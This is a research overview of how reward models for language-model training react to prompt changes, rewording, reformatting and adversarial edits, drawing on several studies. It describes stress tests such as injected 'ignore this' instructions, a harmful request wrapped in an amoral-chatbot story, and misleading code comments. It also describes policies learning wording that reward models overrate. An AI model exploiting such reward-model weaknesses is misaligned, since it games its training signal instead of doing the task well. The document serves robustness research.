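In 2023, Shen and colleagues built a test called Contrast Instructions to detect this weakness. Each item has two similar prompts, $x^A$ and $x^B$, and a good response to each, $y^A$ and $y^B$. In the example about primary colours, prompt A is about subtractive colour models and prompt B about additive ones. Response A is "cyan, magenta, and yellow", and response B is "red, green, and blue".

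The test has two measures. Response consistency keeps the prompt fixed and compares the two responses:

$$\text{Response consistency} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i^A, y_i^A) > r(x_i^A, y_i^B)\big]$$

Instruction consistency keeps the response fixed and compares the two prompts:

$$\text{Instruction consistency} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i^A, y_i^A) > r(x_i^B, y_i^A)\big]$$

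For the colours, the first measure checks whether "cyan, magenta, and yellow" scores higher than "red, green, and blue" on the subtractive question. The second checks whether "cyan, magenta, and yellow" scores higher on the subtractive question than on the additive one.

Shen and colleagues drew the items from four existing data sets, which cover translation, summarisation, tweet paraphrasing and questions from Stack Exchange. To find similar prompts automatically, they used a model that converts sentences into vectors, and kept pairs of prompts with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9. A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, so the upper limit is meant to exclude prompts with the same meaning.

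They then tested reward models based on LLaMa-7B, either training one for each data set or one for all four.

| | Response consistency | Instruction consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| One reward model per data set | 53.6 | 49.4 |
| One reward model for all four | 53.0 | 48.8 |
| People | 82.8 | 81.7 |

The first kind of reward model averaged 75.6% accuracy on ordinary preference pairs from the same four data sets. It could often pick the better of two responses, even though it could hardly match a response to its prompt.

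A reward model that ignored the prompt would have a response consistency near 50%. It would give each response the same score under both prompts, so the higher-scoring response would be right for one prompt and wrong for the other. Response consistency on the summarisation data was only 47.7%, which suggests that the reward models came close to ignoring the prompt. They did so even though the summaries in one item, for example, should be easy to match to their articles, since the first article is about a woman who lost her home in a storm and the second is about a couple who struggled to have children.

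The results come from a single 7-billion-parameter language model, which Shen and colleagues adapted by training only a small number of added parameters. The human scores are majority votes by three of the paper's own authors on 100 randomly chosen items, so they only roughly show how well careful readers can do. Some items may have no clear answer. In one, both tweets are about EJ Manuel being the first quarterback picked in a draft, and either paraphrase would fit either tweet. But the gap between people and reward models is nearly 30 points, far too large for these problems to explain.

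### Remedies and their effect on chatbots

Shen and colleagues tried two remedies that require few resources. The first, ConvexDA, creates five versions of the responses in each preference pair by replacing words with synonyms, then replaces the original pair in the training data with one of the most unusual versions. The second, RewardFusion, finds training examples that are almost identical to the prompt and response, and averages their scores with the original score. Together, the remedies raised response consistency from 53.6 to 57.3 and instruction consistency from 49.4 to 54.1.

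The small gains are unsurprising. ConvexDA leaves the prompts unchanged, and RewardFusion mainly smooths out random variation between similar inputs. Neither gives the reward model examples where changing the prompt makes a response wrong.

A reward model fine-tuned on items in the Contrast Instructions format did better, reaching 64.2 and 62.9, though Shen and colleagues call this comparison unfair because the training and test items have the same format. The model's accuracy on ordinary preference pairs rose by only one point, to 76.6%, so a developer who measured only that would have missed most of the change.

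To see whether prompt sensitivity affects the trained policy, Shen and colleagues trained two chatbots on Stack Exchange questions, the first with a standard reward model and the second with one fine-tuned on contrast-format examples. They report that raters who compared the chatbots' answers to 500 questions preferred the second chatbot's answer in 42.2% of cases and the first's in 31.1%, and were unsure about the rest. The raters judged 52% of the second chatbot's answers acceptable, compared with 44% of the first's, but also rejected slightly more of them (28% compared with 26%).

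The second chatbot's answers were also more useful, scoring 57.8% compared with 50.9%. Factuality and relevance barely changed, with relevance at about 92% for both chatbots. The standard reward model for Stack Exchange had a response consistency of 50.1%, so a policy can evidently stay on topic even if its reward model is bad at matching answers to similar questions. The policy could already answer questions before reinforcement learning, so the reward model probably had few off-topic answers to judge.

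This experiment is weak evidence that prompt sensitivity itself improves a chatbot. It compares only two training runs, and the second reward model had received extra training that could have improved it in other ways. Shen and colleagues also did not use ConvexDA or RewardFusion for either chatbot, so the experiment provides no evidence about those methods.

### Scores for different prompts may not be comparable

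Instruction consistency has a problem that response consistency doesn't have. It compares scores for two different prompts, and Bradley-Terry training never determines how these should relate. Suppose someone adds an amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt to every score. The difference between two responses to that prompt stays the same:

$$\big[r(x,y_1)+c(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_2)+c(x)\big]=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

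The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding the same offset to both scores doesn't change it. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that training therefore leaves these prompt offsets undetermined. Two reward models can have the same loss and pairwise accuracy but different instruction consistency.

A reward model might score the answers to the two colour questions as follows. In the last column, every score for the additive question is 3 points higher.

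| Response | Subtractive question | Additive question | Additive question with offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyan, magenta, yellow | 2.0 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Red, green, blue | 0.5 | 1.9 | 4.9 |

Without the offset, the reward model passes every comparison. With the offset, it still ranks the responses correctly for both questions, but "cyan, magenta, yellow" scores higher on the additive question (3.8) than on the subtractive one (2.0), so instruction consistency over the two responses drops from 100% to 50%.

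The offset can't raise the score in the same way. An offset that favours prompt B helps with response B and hurts with response A, so if the order of the two prompts is random, large offsets only push the result towards 50%. A high instruction consistency is therefore good evidence of prompt sensitivity, but a low one, such as the 49.4% that Shen and colleagues found, could mean either that the reward model ignores the prompt or that its offsets are large. Their response consistency of 53.6% is stronger evidence because offsets can't affect it.

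A tester can remove the offsets by combining all four scores and checking whether

$$\big[r(x^A,y^A)-r(x^A,y^B)\big]+\big[r(x^B,y^B)-r(x^B,y^A)\big]>0$$

Each bracket contains two scores for the same prompt, so the offset cancels. In the colour example, the sum is 1.5 + 1.1 = 2.6 with or without the extra 3 points. The general quality of each response also cancels, because each response appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum therefore measures only how well the responses fit their own prompts.

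Some kinds of training do determine the offsets. If a reward model learns to predict people's ratings, a wrong offset increases the loss. Wen and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry loss but added a term based on the square of each score, which is meant to keep scores close to zero. Such a term determines the offset, but only by centring each prompt's scores on zero, whether the responses are good or bad.

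### When prompt offsets affect policy training

Offsets make no difference in best-of-N sampling, which only compares responses to the same prompt. They also cancel in GRPO and in the simplest form of policy gradient training, because an offset shifts a response's score and the average for its prompt by the same amount.

In PPO, the offset for a prompt cancels only if a second network, which predicts how much reward the policy will receive, has learned that offset. Otherwise, PPO raises or lowers the probabilities of all the sampled responses to that prompt together. These shifts average out over many samples, but they add noise and can slow learning.

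Offsets can also do harm if the developer divides the rewards in a batch by their overall standard deviation. Suppose the scores for each prompt have a standard deviation of 1, and the offsets have a standard deviation of 3. The overall standard deviation is then $\sqrt{1+9}$, or about 3.2, and the division shrinks the differences between responses to less than a third of their size.

Comparisons across prompts matter most when developers use a reward model to select training data. They may keep the top 30% of responses, or every response above a threshold, and an offset can then determine which prompts are represented. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this with reward models built on Qwen3-1.7B and trained on people's ratings of four responses to each prompt. One version learned both the average rating for each prompt and the differences between responses, and a second learned only the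 differences. The second was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt, with a pairwise accuracy of 76.1% compared with 75.3%. But when each version selected the top 30% of responses to new prompts, the second's selection had an average rating of 3.23 out of 4, compared with 3.35 for the first's. A random selection would have averaged 2.85.

In practice, the offsets of published reward models are not arbitrary. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six models by subtracting from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Three of the six had been trained only on preference pairs, so their offsets contained useful information that the loss had not required. One likely reason is that the same network scores every prompt, and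 good responses to different prompts often have similar features.

Better selection did not lead to a better policy in their experiment. They used direct preference optimisation to train one policy on data selected with the original scores and another on data selected with the adjusted scores. Two language-model judges found no difference between the policies. However, the judges' verdicts often changed with the order of the responses, so the comparison could easily have missed a small improvement.

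### Giving current reward models the wrong prompt

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested whether current reward models give a response a lower score when it is paired with a different prompt. They scored each response under its own prompt and under four others chosen at random. A reward model passed if the response scored highest under its own prompt, which would happen 20% of the time by chance. They also measured the average drop in score, in standard deviations of the original scores, both for the random prompts and for related prompts that asked for something else.

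| Reward model | Own prompt scored highest | Drop with random prompts | Drop with related prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 99% | 3.16 | 2.16 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 99% | 3.65 | 1.90 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 99% | 3.25 | 2.16 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 3.60 | 2.55 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 94% | 3.37 | 1.77 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 88% | 1.09 | 1.08 |

Like instruction consistency, this test compares scores across prompts, but offsets can't explain such high results. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski confirmed this by replacing every response with the same polite sentence, so that only the prompt could affect the score. The original prompt then beat the random ones about 20% of the time, as expected by chance. Offsets did help two reward models, DPA and Skywork-Reward-Llama, with the related prompts. The original prompt beat three related ones in 43% and 47%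 of cases, well above the 25% expected by chance, but with the real responses these two models reached 94% or more.

These results look far better than those from 2023, but the tests aren't equally hard. Two random prompts are usually about different subjects, whereas the two colour questions differ in one word. The Focus domain of RewardBench 2, which uses altered prompts, is closer to response consistency, and its best score was 98.4. Reward models do worse when the prompt only determines which style is best, as in *RMGAP*, where the highest pairwise accuracy was about 70%. Current reward models are therefore good at detecting responses that answer a different question, but less good at detecting those that answer the right question in the wrong way.

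The training method also affects how much a reward model's score drops when the prompt is wrong. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained versions of Qwen3-1.7B on the same preference pairs, some with the Bradley-Terry loss and some to predict each response's rating. With a wrong prompt, the score dropped by about 2.0 standard deviations in the Bradley-Terry models and 2.8 in the models trained to predict ratings. As in the experiment by Shen and colleagues, pairwise accuracy did not reflect the difference. It was about 75% on held-out pairs for both kinds of model.

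### Removing the question from a maths problem

The scores that reward models give to reasoning sometimes hardly depend on the prompt. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had reward models choose among several solutions to each maths problem, first with the question, then without it, and then with the question from a different problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four sets of problems. The Skywork models chose from 16 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the Llama-based ones from 8 solutions by a much weaker model with 1 billion parameters.

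| Reward model | No selection | Correct question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process model, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork process model, 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama outcome model, 8B | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama process model, 8B | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

When the Skywork models chose without the question, results fell by only 0.4 and 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. However, choosing with the question had improved results by only 2 to 3 points, so a large drop wasn't possible. Results fell by 3.0 and 1.9 points for the Llama-based models, which had more room for improvement. Across the four reward models, selection without the question kept between 71% and 93% of the benefit.

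Xu and colleagues conclude that these reward models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent, rather than whether it solves the problem. To support this, they also tested the models with parts of the solution removed. For the Skywork models, cutting the second half of the steps removed nearly all of the benefit. The pattern is less clear for the Llama outcome model, which did about equally well without the question (32.2), the first half of the steps (32.2) or the second half (32.6).

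The results with wrong questions show that the reward models do use the question when they have one. With a wrong question, the Llama-based models chose worse solutions than the policy produced without selection. Xu and colleagues also replaced the numbers in the questions with random ones, which changed the scores more than removing the question did, especially on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Offsets are less of a concern here than in Contrast Instructions, because Xu and colleagues focus on reward models that learn to estimate the probability that a solution is correct, and this training determines how scores for different prompts compare.

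A reward model may not need the question because the solution usually reveals it. A worked solution tends to include the numbers from the problem and the quantity being calculated, so a reader could often find an arithmetic mistake without seeing the question. The question becomes necessary when a solution is coherent but solves a different problem, for example by treating "at least three" as "exactly three". Such solutions may be rare among 8 or 16 ordinary attempts, in which case average results would be a poor measure of whether a reward model catches them. Reinforcement learning could make them more common if the reward model overrates them.

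### Training reward models to use the prompt

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, try to make reward models' scores depend more on the prompt. They train a small network to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response alone. If the reconstruction is close, the response probably addresses the prompt. They train it on four different responses to each prompt, which should teach it to rely on what the responses have in common and ignore differences in style.

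The reconstruction error $s$, which is lower for responses that fit the prompt better, then enters the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}+k\,(s_{\text{chosen}}-s_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where $k$ controls the strength of the effect. If the chosen response fits the prompt better than the rejected one, the added term is negative, and the reward model has to put a larger gap between the two scores to reach the same loss. If the chosen response fits less well, a smaller gap is enough. The reward model therefore learns more from pairs in which people preferred the response that fits the prompt.

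In a test of 300 responses, the error was lower for the original than for a restyled version in 87.7% of cases. The error did not separate chosen responses from rejected ones (the result was close to 50%), so it measures something other than general quality. Adding this error measure to the training of a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.22% to 86.83%.

Under this method, a refusal of a harmful request can look off-topic next to a response that complies, because the refusal contains little about the request. To avoid rewarding compliance, the training switches off the added term when the chosen response fits the prompt much less well than the rejected one. The method may do little for near-identical prompts, such as the two colour questions. These probably have very similar numerical representations, so an answer to one would be almost as good for reconstructing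 the other.

### Rewriting the prompts of a benchmark

Wen and colleagues also changed prompts, but to test what happens when a reward model's accuracy is measured on different prompts from those used to optimise the policy and measure its regret. In their main experiment, the prompts were the same. Developers can rarely arrange this, because users will ask things that no benchmark contains. Wen and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite a growing share of the test prompts and left the policy's prompts unchanged. In one version, GPT-4o was supposed to change the wording and keep the meaning. In the other, it wrote a new prompt of the same category.

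They then checked how well accuracy on the rewritten test predicted policy regret. Paraphrasing had relatively little effect for best-of-N sampling, but for PPO, the rank correlation between accuracy and regret fell steadily as the share of paraphrased prompts grew.

This result is about how far a benchmark's predictions carry over to other prompts, not whether a reward model's scores are stable. Wen and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the golden reward model, which also judged the responses to the rewritten prompts. If a paraphrase changed both models' rankings in the same way, accuracy would stay the same even though neither ranking was stable. And if the rewriting made every reward model slightly less accurate, but some more than others, the benchmark could predict regret less well even if each model's rankings had hardly changed.

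Even the paraphrases did not always keep the meaning. GPT-4o had instructions to turn any safety-related prompt into a new, safe one, and about a quarter of RewardBench's preference pairs are in its Safety section. A request for help with a crime could therefore become a harmless question, for which a refusal is no longer the best response. Some of the decline for PPO may come from this change of subject rather than the new wording.

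## Stability under rewording and reformatting

People can often change the wording or layout of a prompt and its responses without changing which response is better. A reward model is stable if its ranking then stays the same. If $\tilde{x}$, $\tilde{y}_1$ and $\tilde{y}_2$ are the changed versions, a stable reward model satisfies

$$r(x,y_1)>r(x,y_2)\iff r(\tilde x,\tilde y_1)>r(\tilde x,\tilde y_2)$$

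Some changes, such as a careful paraphrase, keep the meaning of the text. Others alter its content or quality but not the correct ranking of the responses. For example, adding random typing errors to an accurate response and an inaccurate one makes both worse, but the accurate one is still better.

Stability alone isn't a sign of quality, because a reward model that ignores the prompt is also stable when someone rewords it.

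### Stable scores and stable rankings

Rewording can change a reward model's scores without changing its ranking, as in this example:

| | Response A (better) | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Both reworded | 0.5 | −0.5 |

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga et al., 2025) mainly tests whether a reward model's ranking of two responses is stable, because few changes leave a text exactly as good as before. For example, putting quotation marks around a response keeps its meaning but looks odd, so a slightly lower score may be fair. But if both responses get quotation marks, their ranking should stay the same.

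However, a stable ranking isn't enough for training. In the example, the reworded version of A scores lower than the original version of B, so wording affects the score more than quality does. A policy chooses its own wording, so it would learn to use the wording that scores higher. A test that always rewords both responses would miss this problem. Rewording only the prompt is less of a concern if it shifts the scores of all responses equally, because such a shift acts as a prompt offset and cancels in best-of-N sampling and GRPO.

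Wu and colleagues found that some changes moved the scores drastically but had little effect on accuracy. They warn that this could make reinforcement learning unstable.

### What accuracy hides

Even for rankings, accuracy can stay the same while many verdicts change. Suppose a reward model ranks 80 of 100 preference pairs correctly before and after a rewording:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
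| Right before | 70 | 10 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 10 |

Accuracy is 80% before and after the change, but 20 verdicts are different. In general, if accuracy goes from $p$ to $q$, the share of changed verdicts is at least $|p-q|$ and at most the smaller of $p+q$ and $2-p-q$. If accuracy drops from 90% to 76%, between 14% and 34% of verdicts have changed.

To measure stability, a tester has to compare the verdicts one by one, as *RMGAP* does for paraphrased prompts. Wu and colleagues instead report the drop in accuracy, which gives only the minimum number of changed verdicts. An increase in accuracy is also a sign of instability. When Wu and colleagues appended a random Twitter username, the accuracy of QRM-Llama3.1-8B rose from 71% to 80%, so at least 9% of its verdicts changed.

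### Twenty-eight changes to RewardBench

Wu and colleagues built reWordBench by applying 28 kinds of change to items from the first RewardBench. Nine are "controlled" changes, which insert the original text into a fixed template or encode the prompt. Ten are "naturalistic" and imitate noise in real text, such as typos, paraphrases and speech recognition errors. The other nine target particular subjects, with five for Python code or maths and four for safety.

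The tests covered seven discriminative reward models with 3 to 27 billion parameters and three generative ones with 8 or 70 billion, all near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. The table shows some of the results, with losses in percentage points averaged over the ten models.

| Change | Family | Average loss | Lowest accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the prompt and responses | Controlled | 0 | 74% |
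| One word deleted from each text | Naturalistic | 2 | 76% |
| Answer formats of the two maths solutions swapped | Targeted | 10 | 53% |
| Chosen response placed before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | Controlled | 17 | 44% |
| Harmful request embedded in a story about an amoral chatbot | Targeted | 19 | 8% |
| Prompt encoded by moving each letter two places in the alphabet | Controlled | 26 | 19% |
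| The other response's program appended to each program | Targeted | 48 | 13% |
| "Bad" comments added to correct code, "good" comments to faulty code | Targeted | 59 | 10% |

With the misleading comments, eight of the ten models scored below the 50% expected by chance, so the comments often influenced the models more than the code did. Adding "bad" to every line of both programs lowered accuracy by only about 2 points on average, so clutter did not cause the low scores.

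Seven models also fell below 50% when Wu and colleagues appended the other program to each response. Every program in this set ends with a return statement, so Python never runs the appended code. Both responses then contain the same two programs, and a reward model has to score each response by its first program alone.

Ordinary noise reduced accuracy less. Most models lost between 8 and 16 points on paraphrased items, and usually less than 10 on items with typing errors. Replacing letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets, which computers store as different characters, was much worse and left most models with an accuracy between 51% and 63%.

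Some reward models rely partly on style to tell RewardBench's chosen maths solutions from the rejected ones. All the chosen solutions present the final answer in a box, and all the rejected ones put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 dropped from 95% to 73%, but that of InternLM2-20B-Reward stayed at about 94%.

Wu and colleagues also report that the best discriminative model on the original items was no longer the best after 18 of the 28 changes. This is weak evidence that the models differ in stability, because several of them had almost the same accuracy on the original items. Two other highly ranked models, QRM-Llama3.1-8B (71%) and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 (79%), had surprisingly low accuracy on those items. Wu and colleagues average the results differently from RewardBench, but this seems unlikely to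 explain such low figures. There may have been a problem with how they ran these two models, so the results for these two are less trustworthy.

### Changes that may alter the meaning

A drop in accuracy shows instability only if the correct ranking stayed the same. A paraphrase might change the ranking by correcting the fault in a rejected response or introducing one into the chosen response. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the ranking stays the same when other AI models make the changes, though they checked some of the results by hand.

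Paraphrasing errors would have to be common to explain the results. For a stable reward model with 90% accuracy to lose 14 points, the paraphrases would have to reverse the correct ranking in about 17% of pairs, or make the responses equally good in 35%.

For back-translation, speech recognition errors and deleted words, Wu and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the original and changed text. This is a loose check, since Shen and colleagues looked for prompts with *different* meanings at similarities between 0.75 and 0.9, although they measured similarity with a different model, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

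Some of the controlled changes are also questionable. If a prompt quotes a response and says to ignore it, a response that repeats the quoted text could seem to disobey the prompt. The encoded prompts test whether a reward model can decode a cipher, which is a different skill from judging reworded text. In the paper's example of a two-letter shift, the instructions wrongly call it a shift of 13 letters. Most models still ranked 60% to 80% of the pairs with encoded prompts correctly, probably by judging the responses alone.

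### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then tried to make a reward model more stable. They used a language model to paraphrase each response in a set of human-rated responses, and penalised the reward model for scoring the two versions differently:

$$\mathcal{L}=\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the human rating, $\tilde{y}$ is the paraphrase and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table compares the result with ordinary training by percent accuracy on the original and changed items.

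| RewardBench section | Ordinary training | Loss | With the penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 15.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 16.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 | 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 9.2 | 78.9 → 73.1 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 20.7 | 84.9 → 69.1 | 15.8 |

The penalty roughly halved the accuracy lost on changed items in Chat and Chat Hard, but ordinary accuracy fell in all four sections. That fall accounts for about half of the reduction in loss on Chat Hard and all of it on Safety, where accuracy on the changed items also fell. Wu and colleagues consider accuracy on the changed items a better sign of quality, since a reward model can raise its ordinary accuracy by learning cues such as the maths format. With the penalty, accuracy on the changed items rose in every section except Safety.

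Training used only paraphrases, but the reward model also became more stable under other changes. On Chat Hard, the loss from paraphrasing hardly changed (6.6 points before and 6.4 after), while the loss from all other changes fell from 17.1 points to 8.9. The penalty therefore seems to have a more general effect than teaching the reward model to recognise paraphrases.

The penalty can improve robustness much more than it reduces ordinary accuracy. Wu and colleagues tested prompts that contained the chosen response and an instruction to ignore it. Accuracy on these prompts was 28.2% without the penalty and 72.0% with the strongest penalty they tried, while accuracy on the original items fell from 85.5% to 80.2%.

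They also used both reward models to choose among 64 responses to each prompt, and to select responses for training a policy. A language-model judge preferred the more stable reward model's results in up to 59% of comparisons. The same model had written the paraphrases, but a second judge from another developer gave similar results.

### How Reward Auditor tests for lost confidence

A drop in accuracy can also be due to chance, especially on a small test set. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical test to check whether a change systematically weakens a reward model's preference for the better response.

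Each test applies one kind of change to every preference pair in a set. Five of the ten kinds alter the prompt to imitate careless users, for example by adding typing errors or a random web link. The other five alter the responses. For example, a language model may replace words with synonyms, expand the text or translate it.

For each pair $i$, the reward model's confidence in the chosen response is its Bradley-Terry probability. The drop in confidence is $d_i=M_i-M'_i$, where $M_i$ is the confidence before the change and $M'_i$ is the confidence after it. Measuring confidence can reveal changes that accuracy misses, such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.55, where the model still prefers the chosen response.

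The effect size is the average loss divided by the standard deviation of the losses, and the test statistic also takes the number of pairs $N$ into account:

$$e=\frac{\bar d}{\text{sd}(d)},\qquad t=e\sqrt{N}$$

To find out whether chance could explain the average loss, they randomly flip the signs of the individual losses many times and recalculate $t$. If the change had no systematic effect, gains and losses of the same size would be equally likely, so the flipped data should look much like the real data. With $B$ random flips, of which $c$ give a $t$ at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

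$$p=\frac{c+1}{B+1}$$

Suppose six pairs lose 0.10, 0.05, 0.08, −0.02, 0.06 and 0.09 in confidence. The average loss is 0.06 and the standard deviation is about 0.043, so the effect size is about 1.4. There are 64 ways to assign plus and minus signs to these six numbers, and only the observed assignment and the all-positive one give an average of 0.06 or more. The exact p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03, so a loss this consistent would be unusual if the change had no effect.

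Testing a perfectly stable reward model on ten kinds of change, each at the 5% level, would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time if the tests were independent. To limit false alarms, Zang and colleagues adapt the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep them to an average of 5% of findings. With ten tests, the standard version accepts a single finding only if its p-value is at most 0.005, but accepts five if all five p-values are at most 0.025. The adapted version uses looser thresholds for groups of changes that appear to contain many real effects.

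A reward model fails if the loss is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds the tester's tolerance. A tiny loss therefore doesn't count as a failure just because the test set is large.

The method can miss changes that cancel out. In the earlier example, where ten verdicts flipped each way, the average loss of confidence could be close to zero, and the reward model would pass. A reward model that becomes much more confident after a change also passes, even though its scores have changed. The method needs numerical scores, so it doesn't suit judges that only name a winner.

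### Which reward models lost confidence

Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models on RM-Bench, a set of preference pairs for chat, maths, code and safety. On the chat pairs, they found significant losses for the following numbers of models:

| Change | Applied to | Models affected (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks and other emphasis | Prompt | 2 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 3 |
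| Typing errors | Prompt | 11 |
| Random username | Prompt | 12 |
| Random web link | Prompt | 13 |
| Longer version | Responses | 4 |
| Structured layout | Responses | 9 |
| Longer, structured translation | Responses | 11 |
| Synonyms | Responses | 20 |
| Translation | Responses | 22 |

Confidence fell for 22 models under at least one kind of change. According to the paper's text, 21 had problems with both prompt and response changes, but its table shows only 15.

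Zang and colleagues suggest that reward models rely more on particular words than on meaning, because synonyms and translation did the most harm. They also write that these two changes alter the "semantic core" of a response, but elsewhere call the changed responses semantically equivalent. If a synonym makes a good answer less accurate, lower confidence in that answer is justified.

A model with no significant losses isn't necessarily stable. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 has none in the table, although its effect size for translation is 0.18. Qwen3-8B has a significant loss for synonyms with a smaller effect size, 0.11. On the same pairs, a larger effect should be more significant, so the correction for multiple tests may explain the difference. In reWordBench, the same Skywork model lost 15 points of accuracy on paraphrased items.

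In maths and code, few reward models lost confidence. Zang and colleagues conclude that reward models are more robust in objective subjects, but this may overstate their robustness. A reward model that is only guessing has no confidence to lose, so it would also appear robust. Zang and colleagues also used fairly mild changes, whereas the misleading comments in reWordBench caused the largest losses of all in code.

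The safety results were much worse. RM-Bench divides its safety pairs into prompts that a chatbot should answer and prompts that it should refuse, and many reward models' confidence fell on both. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, for example, was very stable on code but not on safety. More models had problems on the safety pairs in RewardBench 2 than on those in RM-Bench, and the losses were larger. For Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and InternLM2-20B-Reward, the total effect was several times as large as on RM-Bench. A reward model can therefore look stable on one set of safety pairs and unstable on another.

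Reward models that were sensitive to changes in the prompt also tended to be sensitive to changes in the responses. The rank correlation was 0.90 for prompts that a chatbot should refuse, 0.70 for code, 0.65 for safe prompts and 0.47 for chat. It was 0.38 for maths, which was not statistically significant.

### Stability and the trained policy

Zang and colleagues also tested whether the losses of confidence matter in training. They chose five reward models that lost little confidence on chat and five that lost a lot, and used PPO to train two policies with each. They trained one policy normally. For the other, they added noise to the prompts and steered it towards responses with unusual styles. GPT-5 then compared the two policies on 100 prompts, with instructions to ignore style, length and language.

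The more confidence a reward model lost, the less often the policy from the noisy training won (rank correlation −0.88). The change in the reward model's accuracy was a much weaker predictor of the win rate, with a correlation of −0.26 that could easily be due to chance.

This is a good reason to measure confidence as well as accuracy, but −0.88 probably overstates the relationship. It is based on only ten reward models, which Zang and colleagues chose from the two extremes, and they measured the losses on the same prompts used for training. The comparison also measures how much noise harms training rather than how good the policies are, so a poor reward model could do well by producing two equally bad policies.

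### Teaching a reward model which differences matter

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that should determine how good an answer is, such as accuracy and relevance, then rewrites existing answers to improve or worsen one of these qualities. The original and the rewrite form a new preference pair, which trains the reward model to respond to that quality.

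Crome also includes pairs that should be ties. Srivastava and colleagues take two answers to one question and attach them to an unrelated question. Both answers are now useless, so the reward model should give them the same score, even if one is longer or better formatted. If the scores differ by $\Delta$, the loss for such a pair is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

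This is lowest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to about 1.13 when they differ by 2 points. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which superficial features mislead the reward model.

Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome with three language models and two types of reward model, and average accuracy on RewardBench rose in all six cases. With Gemma-2-9B and a reward model that compares two responses directly, it rose from 81.2% to 87.8%. The gains came from the Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning categories, while accuracy on Chat fell by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points in each case.

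The Crome paper measures stability on its own version of reWordBench, with 23 kinds of change, because Wu and colleagues had not yet released theirs. The reward model trained with Crome had the highest accuracy under 21 of them, but much of its advantage came from higher accuracy on the original items. It was only slightly more stable than the model trained with RRM, an earlier method that adds training pairs with responses taken from other prompts. Accuracy fell by 19.8% from the original to the changed items with Crome, compared with 21.5% with RRM.

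Some of the gain may also come from the language model that rewrites the answers, because it passes on its own knowledge of what makes an answer good. The main experiments used Gemini 2.0 Flash for this. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, Crome still beat RRM, by 2.6 points on RewardBench and 3.2 points on the changed items.

Tied pairs with an unrelated question gave the highest accuracy on RewardBench. On the changed items, rewriting the rejected answer to match the chosen one's content and labeling the two a tie worked better.

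### Learning from discovered failures

A fixed list of changes can't reveal every weakness of a particular reward model. Researchers have also searched for nonsense inputs that score highly. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, a method that uses the reward model to find readable responses it scores wrongly, then adds them to the model's training data.

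The method looks for good responses with low scores by starting with a policy that has learned to write good responses. At each step, the policy proposes several likely next tokens, and the method favours those that lower the reward model's score. To find bad responses with high scores, it uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and favours tokens that raise the score. The method is meant to keep only the responses that the reward model misranks.

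They do this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already ranks most confidently, because earlier work found that such pairs strongly influence training. This adds about 10% to the training data, whereas RRM makes the data set eight times as large.

REFORM reduced the loss of accuracy from added length, repeated harmful phrases and misspelled harmful words, but it made the reward model slightly less stable when harmful words were capitalised. Ordinary accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one data set and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. With only 512 test pairs in each, chance could explain these drops. Policies trained with the new reward model were about as good as before or slightly better, according to an AI judge that rated how harmful their responses were.

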